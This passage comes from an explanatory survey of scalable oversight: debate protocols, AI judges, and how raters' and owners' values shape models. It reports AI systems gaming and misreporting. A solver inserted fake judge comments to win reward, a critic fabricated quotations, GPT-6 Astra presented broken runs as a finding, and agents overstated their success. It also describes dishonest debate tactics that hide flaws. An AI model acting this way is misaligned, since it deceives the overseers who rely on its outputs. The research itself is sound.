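Splitting the text also removed some of its meaning. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The evidence of their real age was spread across the review, so the critic couldn't fit it into a short quotation.

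In another argument, the subclaims established that a film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading despite a ban in China. They didn't establish the main claim, that the reviewer was glad the film's political message was spreading. Judges missed the gap. The critic couldn't point it out because critics could only quote the review, and a quotation can't show what an argument leaves out. The honest debaters in the digit experiment had the same difficulty when they could not point to a blank spot. Ought suggests letting critics explain their objections and using larger arguments with simpler steps, but did not test these changes.

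Debate gives critics more freedom. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. But the early debates, which had few rules, were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged awkward questions, or made claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer.

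Barnes and colleagues responded with rules that narrow a debate to one small claim. Each new round deals with a single disputed objection, and the judge's verdict on the last round settles the whole debate. Dishonest debaters could still change what they claimed to have meant earlier. To prevent this, the researchers let opponents question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the original statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

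### Flaws that neither debater can find

These rules did not solve what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument with a few wrong steps, and neither debater knows which steps are wrong. This problem arises even when the judge answers every question correctly.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice divides all the numbers that could be the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten more. After several rounds they almost certainly reach a single number that isn't a factor, and Alice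 wins because the judge correctly says so.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because finding factors is so much harder than checking the proof behind Bob's test. But they believe they could construct arguments with hidden flaws for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater looks for relevant claims that are probably true if their answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, and adds many of them without working out which are false. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims probably are too, and together they make the answer easy to defend.

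Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. At the final steps, the debaters disagreed at most about whether a claim was 96% or nearly 100% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, a requirement they consider probably unreasonable. Someone who gets 98% of small questions right is reliable by most standards, but would often not be reliable enough to settle these debates.

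The same problem limits the result about how little a judge has to read. The judge can check Bob's accusation by reading 23 bits only if Bob knows which of the million gates is wrong. Bob can find it by checking every gate, unless the argument has more steps than he could ever check. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2024 method that could apply to contracts, avoids hidden flaws by making debaters write out the whole argument, which is impractical when the argument is very long.

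Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

### Letting a debater be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this for the subclaim she picked, until a person answers the last question. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is large.

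In the example of the large number, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of not containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without it, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, his estimates can be off by only about one point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

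Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a suitable strategy. If each claim splits into very few subclaims, this strategy takes only moderately more computing power than Alice uses. But in the proof, Bob's work grows roughly as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is a factor of about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten.

Bob could also use his new freedom to attack a true claim by casting a little doubt on every step. The proof therefore guarantees that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

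P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and Alice claims that most do. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, her conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. For an argument with 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to defeat it. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

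True claims need a stable argument to win, but false claims lose on average even without one, so the protocol is safe to use when nobody knows whether an argument is stable. However, it rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, so it doesn't give Barnes and Christiano the method they wanted for telling the honest ones from the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, with proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

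The protocol treats the person's final answer as the truth. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so with ρ = 4 and six rounds, the last answer can be worth 4,096 times as much as Alice's opening claim. If people reliably get the last question wrong, Bob does best by predicting their mistake, and training then favours conclusions that follow from the mistake.

Stability gives no guarantee against such mistakes, because it limits only the effect of small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they hope future protocols will address.

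### An overseer who sees only a few words

Small questions could also protect an overseer from manipulation if they are too small to contain an attack. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two kinds of overseer in Christiano's writing on amplification. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever a task contains. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, limited set, and passes other information along without looking at it.

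The restriction guards against inputs that would turn an overseer against the system's purpose, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument. One corrupted overseer could pass the attack to others. Christiano guessed that a set of 100 million possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, the smaller set has room for every two-word phrase and the larger for every seven-word phrase.

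A set of 100 million inputs is small enough to test. One person who spent a minute on each would need about 830 working years, but a large organisation could divide the work. Developers could record the answers in a table and look for dangerous ones. They could then use the table in place of the person, because a table can't be blackmailed or persuaded.

A low-bandwidth overseer loses much of what makes human judgment useful. Translators rely on a sentence's context and tone, and they can't explain everything they know about either. In Ought's experiment, one film review had a paragraph that was clearly favourable as a whole, although no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality. An overseer who saw two words at a time would miss this unless someone had already worked out how to recognise it in tiny steps. The overseer would also have trouble noticing claims that are each true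 but misleading together, which dishonest debaters used in the physics debates.

Supporters of amplification sometimes argue that a system built from human judgments will keep human common sense. This is plausible if the overseers can read freely. But the argument that overseers are safe from manipulation assumes that they see almost nothing, so a developer can't claim both advantages for the same system.

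### Questions about values

Some ways of splitting a question about values change what the system does. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives the example of asking what action a user wants an AI system to take. One way to split this question is to ask first what the user values and then which action best serves those values. If the description of the user's values is slightly wrong, the system will look for the action that best serves the wrong values.

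A low-bandwidth overseer would also need a method, worked out in advance, for answering philosophical questions in small explicit steps, and nobody has one. A person who can read the whole question might do well enough without such a method, at least in familiar cases.

Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees because such judgments have no agreed truth to check against. Splitting a contested question still helps with its factual parts. In the earlier example of two transit plans, different people could estimate how much time each plan would save and how many homes it would destroy, but weighing time saved against homes destroyed may be as contested as the original choice.

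Correct answers to small questions can also lead to a conclusion hardly anyone would accept. Suppose one of the transit plans requires cutting down all 1,000 trees in a park. For each tree, the planners ask whether losing that tree alone would spoil the park, and people correctly answer no. If the planners just combine these 1,000 answers, they will conclude that cutting down every tree is harmless. Someone has to consider the park as a whole to notice the mistake.

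## Can AI judges take the human's place?

When a question is split up, someone still has to judge the parts and put them together. Developers now give much of this work to AI models and other automatic graders. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), for example, an AI judge's verdicts replace human raters' choices as the training reward. But people still decide what these judges look for, and each such decision can affect far more verdicts than any one rater gives.

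### Where people still come in

Some AI judges follow written principles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind told an AI judge of mathematics to ignore persuasive language. It could accept standard undergraduate facts without proof, but had to reject any solution that relied on an unproved advanced theorem. Someone who drew that line differently would change the reward for every solution that cites a theorem. (The principles also carry their writers' values, which matters more outside mathematics.)

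Automatic checks need no judge. A program compares a final answer with a reference answer, or runs code against a set of tests. But people write or approve the reference answers and tests, and a faulty test affects every attempt at its task. While running AI debates about one programming benchmark, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found tests that did not match the task descriptions, and built a corrected version (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews benchmarks for such problems. In October 2026 it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to rate four others (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

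Elasky and colleagues note that attempts to make AI judges more reliable often bring human experts back to design rubrics and select data. Rubric graders score answers against a checklist, so one omission from it can affect every score, as in the earlier example about legal advice.

Other models simulate a human judge by learning from past verdicts, as reward models do. A single bad verdict has little effect on them, but they learn any habit that most raters share. Developers usually test the simulation against additional human verdicts. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that strong AI judges matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time. Those judges also favored long answers, answers in certain positions, and their own answers.

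Written principles and rubrics concentrate influence in a few people. Suppose 500 raters each make 200 comparisons. Each rater contributes 0.2% of the data, and their random slips mostly cancel out. Now suppose an AI judge gives a million verdicts based on a page of instructions that one employee wrote. If a badly worded sentence changes one verdict in ten, it changes 100,000 verdicts, probably in the same direction, so one person's random error becomes a systematic error in the reward.

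On the other hand, a developer can afford to have ten experts check one page, but not 100,000 comparisons. So concentrating influence can be an improvement if the developer spends some of the savings on checking.

### What a model learns from an AI judge

The DeepMind researchers tested what happens when a model trains against a weaker AI judge. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which they kept out of training and used to measure how often the judge was wrong. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favor was the solver's reward.

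The solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments into its solutions, made to look as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers had not changed the judge, and its instructions still told it to ignore persuasive language.

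The researchers then added a critic, which was the same model in a second role. It read the solution and wrote an objection before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's reward.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones scores 0, because its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. If 80% of the answers were right, that judge would still be correct 74% of the time, so accuracy would hide its inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

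Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With one, it stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when an automatic checker supplied the reward. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the AI judge and the checker.

The two-point gain is small, and it comes from comparing three training runs without a critic to four with one. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the peak.

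The critic exploited the judge too. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, so it learned to object anyway. It sometimes objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers stopped this by limiting objections to 50–150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error.

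Exploitation got worse with a weaker judge, which had its hidden reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than fifty words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Giving the solver a chance to reply brought its accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic.

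Simpler remedies failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, than when it judged one at a time. Requiring the solver to write short, numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, made accuracy peak lower and then fall faster. This is some evidence against relying on small steps alone, although the judge still had to decide whether the whole answer was right.

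People did much more in this experiment than write the judge's instructions. They noticed the critic's long objections, chose the word limits and decided which protocol worked. A developer who didn't know any of the answers could still notice a critic that wins nearly every debate. But the researchers needed known answers to show that debate kept the solver accurate.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

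Elasky and colleagues studied single verdicts, without training any models on them. One model attempted a programming problem or visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with a form of consultancy in which the solver argued for its answer without a critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the solution themselves.

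| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge checked the solution, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
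| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

A judge's ability did not predict whether a critic would help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight but benefited greatly, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of its problems and hardly benefited. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it.

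Where critics helped, they made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution, without making them reject many more right ones. In training, accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit, since verdicts were the same 94 to 99% of the time without them. Rebuttals may have been more useful in the DeepMind experiment because its critic had learned in training to make things up.

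The first row of the table gives a range because the result depended on how the researchers worded the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt improved the judge's verdicts without a critic and so halved the critic's advantage. The researchers' choice of wording mattered about as much as adding the critic.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers check in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will test the critic's claims. That's sensible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the first check needs problems with known answers. The results also don't carry over directly to human judges, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a difference between human and AI judges.

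### Cheaper, steadier and easier to test

AI judges have advantages over people. Human labels are expensive, and developers usually collect them before training. By the time a model learns from them, it may be giving quite different answers from those the raters saw. An AI judge can assess new answers as the model produces them.

People's standards also drift. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries at an AI safety event, seven of them in one long evening. A script he used to check his scores showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can run it again on the same entries in a different order.

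But a judge that makes the same mistake every time is easier to exploit. When the DeepMind researchers trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to please the judge suffered less. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas each problem needs different mathematics. A trick that works on a frozen judge can therefore earn rewards throughout training, whereas human raters might not all fall for the same trick.

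AI judges are also easier to test than human raters. A developer can give an AI judge thousands of answers, change only their length or tone, and measure how its verdicts change. Few human raters would tolerate this, and the test itself would affect how they judge. But a developer who finds that a judge prefers long answers still needs to know which of those answers were better.

Better models won't necessarily remove these biases. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, which found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it. If a developer used a model with this preference to grade its successor, the model might reward the successor for resembling it.

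For tasks with reliable known answers, these problems are manageable, and replacing most raters with AI judges seems reasonable. The developer can measure the judge's errors, add a critic and stop if accuracy falls.

### Research without an answer key

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by UK AISI researchers, concerns a harder case, in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The researchers argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

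Some tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, while fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but they make systematic errors on others. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Later experiments and theory corrected them, but a developer who releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

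Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions produces some that experts may disagree about. For example, if an experiment shows that a training method makes a small test model honest, how much does this reveal about a far more capable model? The researchers say that current forms of scalable oversight assume one person can answer each such question clearly and correctly. They still think breaking up the assessment is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are.

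Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would raise them to

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

leaving about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper. The odds would then be about 2 to 1, with a 33% chance that the model is unsafe. The assessment could be far too confident even if every paper correctly states its own uncertainty.

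The researchers accept that human research contains errors, but they expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. This counts against the argument that an AI judge only has to do better than people, since people make these mistakes too. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to a model that it is being tested. An AI reviewer that is a copy of the agent has the same training data and weights, so it may miss the same mistakes.

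*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) already describes a mild example. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so strictly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's staff caught the mistake, but a grader that checked only for a clear finding and supporting data might have passed the report. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of tests on Epoch's own work, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

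AI agents can also overstate how well their research went. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique to match one in a recent paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn that AI will claim greater success. Researchers could check such a claim against a measured score in that test, but a safety assessment has no such score.

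An AI judge might still be better than people at such tasks, but a developer would need evidence of this before relying on it. The UK AISI researchers suggest testing AI judges on questions that experts can judge and other people can't, or on finished research projects too recent for the models to have seen. These tests could show whether AI judges do better than non-experts or can work out results that people already know, but they wouldn't reveal a mistake that the experts share.

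## Do the overseers' own values and interests end up in the model?

Training can go as planned and still give a bad result if the people guiding it want the wrong things. Even if raters read carefully, nobody manipulates them, and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly, the trained model may take on their political leanings, serve the company that employs them, or learn a moral mistake that nearly everyone shares. Political leanings are the easiest to study, because opinion polls show what different groups think. Evidence about companies' interests comes mostly from a few public incidents, and no poll can show which moral views are mistaken.

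### Whose opinions does a model express?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65. For a question with N possible answers on a scale,

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

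where the distance is how many steps along the scale the model's answers are from the group's, on average. If a whole group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale and the model always answers "a fair amount", the similarity is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

The table shows some of the results for two base models, trained only to predict internet text, and two models from the same companies that were also trained on human feedback.

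| Model | Very conservative | Very liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, base (davinci) | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| OpenAI, with feedback (text-davinci-003) | 0.661 | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| AI21, base (j1-grande) | 0.805 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| AI21, with feedback (j1-grande-v2-beta) | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

The answers from OpenAI's base model were about equally close to those of both political extremes, while the answers from its model trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberals and people with high incomes. AI21's model changed much less, so human feedback does not always have this effect. The answers from OpenAI's model also became less like those of every group in the table, partly because it usually gave the same answer to a question more than 99% of the time. For example, its answers almost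 always expressed approval of Joe Biden, although real Democrats disagree about him.

The raters who trained InstructGPT were mostly young people with college degrees, and almost none were over 65. Their demographics fit the results, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated answers for its commercial models. The base models, which were trained without raters, also matched people over 65 poorly, so raters can't be the only cause of the poor match.

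The choice of raters can still affect who benefits. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings of 21 models from about 1,500 people born in 75 countries, then simulated letting small panels choose one model for everybody. Panels of American men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that were slightly better than the representative panels' choices for the population as a whole but worse for non-white Americans, which a developer looking only at average satisfaction would have missed.

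### Separating raters from everything else

To measure the raters' influence, researchers have to change the raters and keep the rest of the training the same. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained copies of seven models on different groups' ratings.

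Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the models, so any bias it had could have affected the comparison.

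How researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for a majority vote. Averaging the ratings achieved 23 points even though it leaves only one score per answer, as a majority vote does, so the amount of data does not fully explain the difference. If two raters find an answer harmless and a third finds it offensive, a majority vote discards the objection, while an average still reflects it.

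Other evidence suggests demographic groups differ less. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, and the rate at which they chose actions showing a given trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. But groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios, and people within a group also disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues, liberals agreed with one another about toxicity much less than would be expected if they shared one standard, and the same was true of women. Recruiting equal numbers from each group therefore doesn't guarantee a full range of opinion.

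Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, instead kept the ratings the same and changed the base model, comparing reward models built on Google's Gemma with ones built on Meta's Llama. When they asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and a Llama one to versions of "freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across 54 similar prompts and ten reward models, those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, while those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement.

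The researchers then trained their own reward models and found that training on more human preferences narrowed the gap, but the two families came close on these values only after about 100,000 comparisons. With a third family, Qwen, the gap remained even then. These tests mostly used single words, so they don't show how much the difference would affect a long answer about whether to move away from one's parents, for example.

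The base model influences the result a second time when training adjusts its answers. Suppose it outputs "love" ten times as often as "freedom", but 55% of raters prefer "freedom". With a penalty strength of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of "freedom" by about 7.4. The odds of "love" fall from 10:1 to about 1.35:1, so the model still outputs "love" 57% of the time, even though most raters prefer "freedom".

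Reward models don't all lean the same way. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven of them with US polls and found that they best matched people from the South with less formal education. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was fairly consistent across the models, which might reflect the internet text that their base models share. But Elle's method turns rewards into percentages, so a reward model that barely distinguishes between answers would seem close to any evenly divided group.

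A political lean can also appear without political feedback. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models, including models trained only to prefer true statements, leaned left on most topics but right on taxes. The researchers tried to rule out political content and writing style in the training data as causes, but did not find the source.

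Whether raters' influence is a fault depends on what the developer wanted from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgment to more answers, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have legitimate authority to decide. If a guideline requires political neutrality and a rater rewards answers that favour his party, he has failed to extend the developer's judgment. If the developer wants evidence of what conservatives find insulting, it needs conservative raters and shouldn't correct their answers. If raters have authority, as voters do, the developer needs a good reason to overrule them. The paper recommends separate rating processes for these purposes, each with suitable raters and instructions.

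### The interests of the owner

Companies have an interest that few raters share in how their chatbots describe them. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in another user's test, 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited on the conflict referred to Musk's views.

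xAI does not seem to have told Grok to do this. The standing instructions that Willison obtained asked for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it compared both sides' arguments at length. In a third user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could "align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, and said that it was also working on a fix to the model itself, as The Decoder (2025) reported. If the explanation is right, an owner's opinions can influence a model's answers even if no rater ever rewarded them. A developer would not find this problem by checking the ratings.

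xAI made other changes on purpose. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a concern of his, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok using the standing instructions from different dates. By 11 July 2025, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* adds that a version for businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. Since the reporters recreated the older versions by changing the instructions, raters' opinions can't explain the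 shift.

An owner's opinions and interests can differ. Musk might sincerely believe that low birth rates are the greatest threat, and he gains little if Grok agrees. But in February 2025, an instruction briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, which protected Musk's reputation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an employee.

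A model's strong political lean doesn't by itself show whose interests it serves. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an October 2026 test in which the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US election races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. When the models chose a major-party candidate, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. Each model refused to answer in more than a fifth of cases.

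Grok's choices seem to have depended partly on its web searches. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. They did not establish how much of either model's lean came from its training, its instructions or the sources it found. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its service for developers and demanded a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to say whom to vote for, according to Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026).

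A company's interests can conflict with its users' even without an outspoken owner. In amplification, the overseer might be an engineer at a technology company and the user a customer. If training succeeds, the model helps the customer only as far as the engineer wants it to, and the engineer has to follow company policy. Some limits are reasonable, such as refusing to help a customer rob a bank, but the same arrangement could produce a shopping assistant that hides a competitor's lower price.

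LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that calling a system aligned is incomplete without saying for whom. A system can meet its developer's goals and be open to inspection, yet still serve the developer at the expense of people it affects. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a governance problem that institutions have to manage continually. Better raters would not fix the shopping assistant, because the fault lies in what the company asked them to reward.

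### What if nearly everyone is wrong?

Majorities in the past sincerely supported serious wrongs. If a developer had trained a model in 1850 on the judgments of white voters in a slave-owning American state, careful raters would have rewarded defences of slavery, and an accurate reward model would have predicted those choices. More raters from the same population would have confirmed them. People today have no special reason to think they are the first generation without such errors, so a model that learns their values faithfully will probably learn some moral mistakes too. The treatment of farm animals may be one such mistake, though people disagree.

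Moral views have improved even though children also learn their society's values. Every generation contains dissenters, and reform often begins with them. Training can make dissent much rarer in a model's answers than it is among people. Suppose that 60% of raters accept a practice and 40% condemn it, and that the model initially gives each view half the time. In the earlier example of the confident wrong answer, a 60% majority multiplied the odds 58-fold. The same increase in the odds of acceptance would leave condemnation in fewer than 2% of answers. The model may still be able to explain the minority's arguments if asked, because they were in its original training text, but someone who does not know that the arguments exist is less likely to ask.

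### Learning what people would want on reflection

A common reply is that a model should learn what people would endorse after careful thought, instead of what they approve of now. Irving and Askell's definition of human values already allows for people to correct their views by reflecting on them. Some slave owners might have changed their minds if they had listened to enslaved people and followed the arguments without fear of losing money.

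Reflection can also lead people astray. Someone might reason his way to a theory on which killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, even though he feels that killing them is wrong. Here his instinct is the better guide. But instincts developed in familiar situations, and Wei Dai gives an example where they offer little help. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to have feelings. It is unclear whether switching the game off would be wrong, and whether it matters if the player saves it first or if identical creatures exist in another copy. Leaving the game running forever might also be wrong, because it could waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

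Wei Dai suggests that an AI system might ultimately answer to idealised versions of people who think in a safe and supportive setting where nobody can manipulate them. In the meantime, the system could learn from real people and rely on them less if they became corrupted. Critics worry that people thinking from a safe distance might understand a situation less well than those who live through it. The idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgment, but they might avoid a painful one, such as torture, even if it would teach them something important.

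Somebody also has to decide what counts as good reflection. Two panels could each spend a year considering assisted dying, one hearing mainly from doctors and patients who want the option and the other mainly from disabled people who fear pressure to use it. Both may reason carefully and still reach opposite conclusions. A developer who chooses the participants, the witnesses and the length of the discussion can therefore influence the outcome without telling anyone what to think.

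The developer can't check the result against people's actual choices, because the method is supposed to depart from those choices when they are mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, since separating a person's values from their errors requires assumptions that the developer can't get from behaviour. Running several kinds of reflection would at least show which conclusions depend on the method. If they all lead to the conclusion that a practice raters now accept is wrong, the developer has some reason to doubt the raters, though every method might produce the same error.

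### Keeping values open to revision

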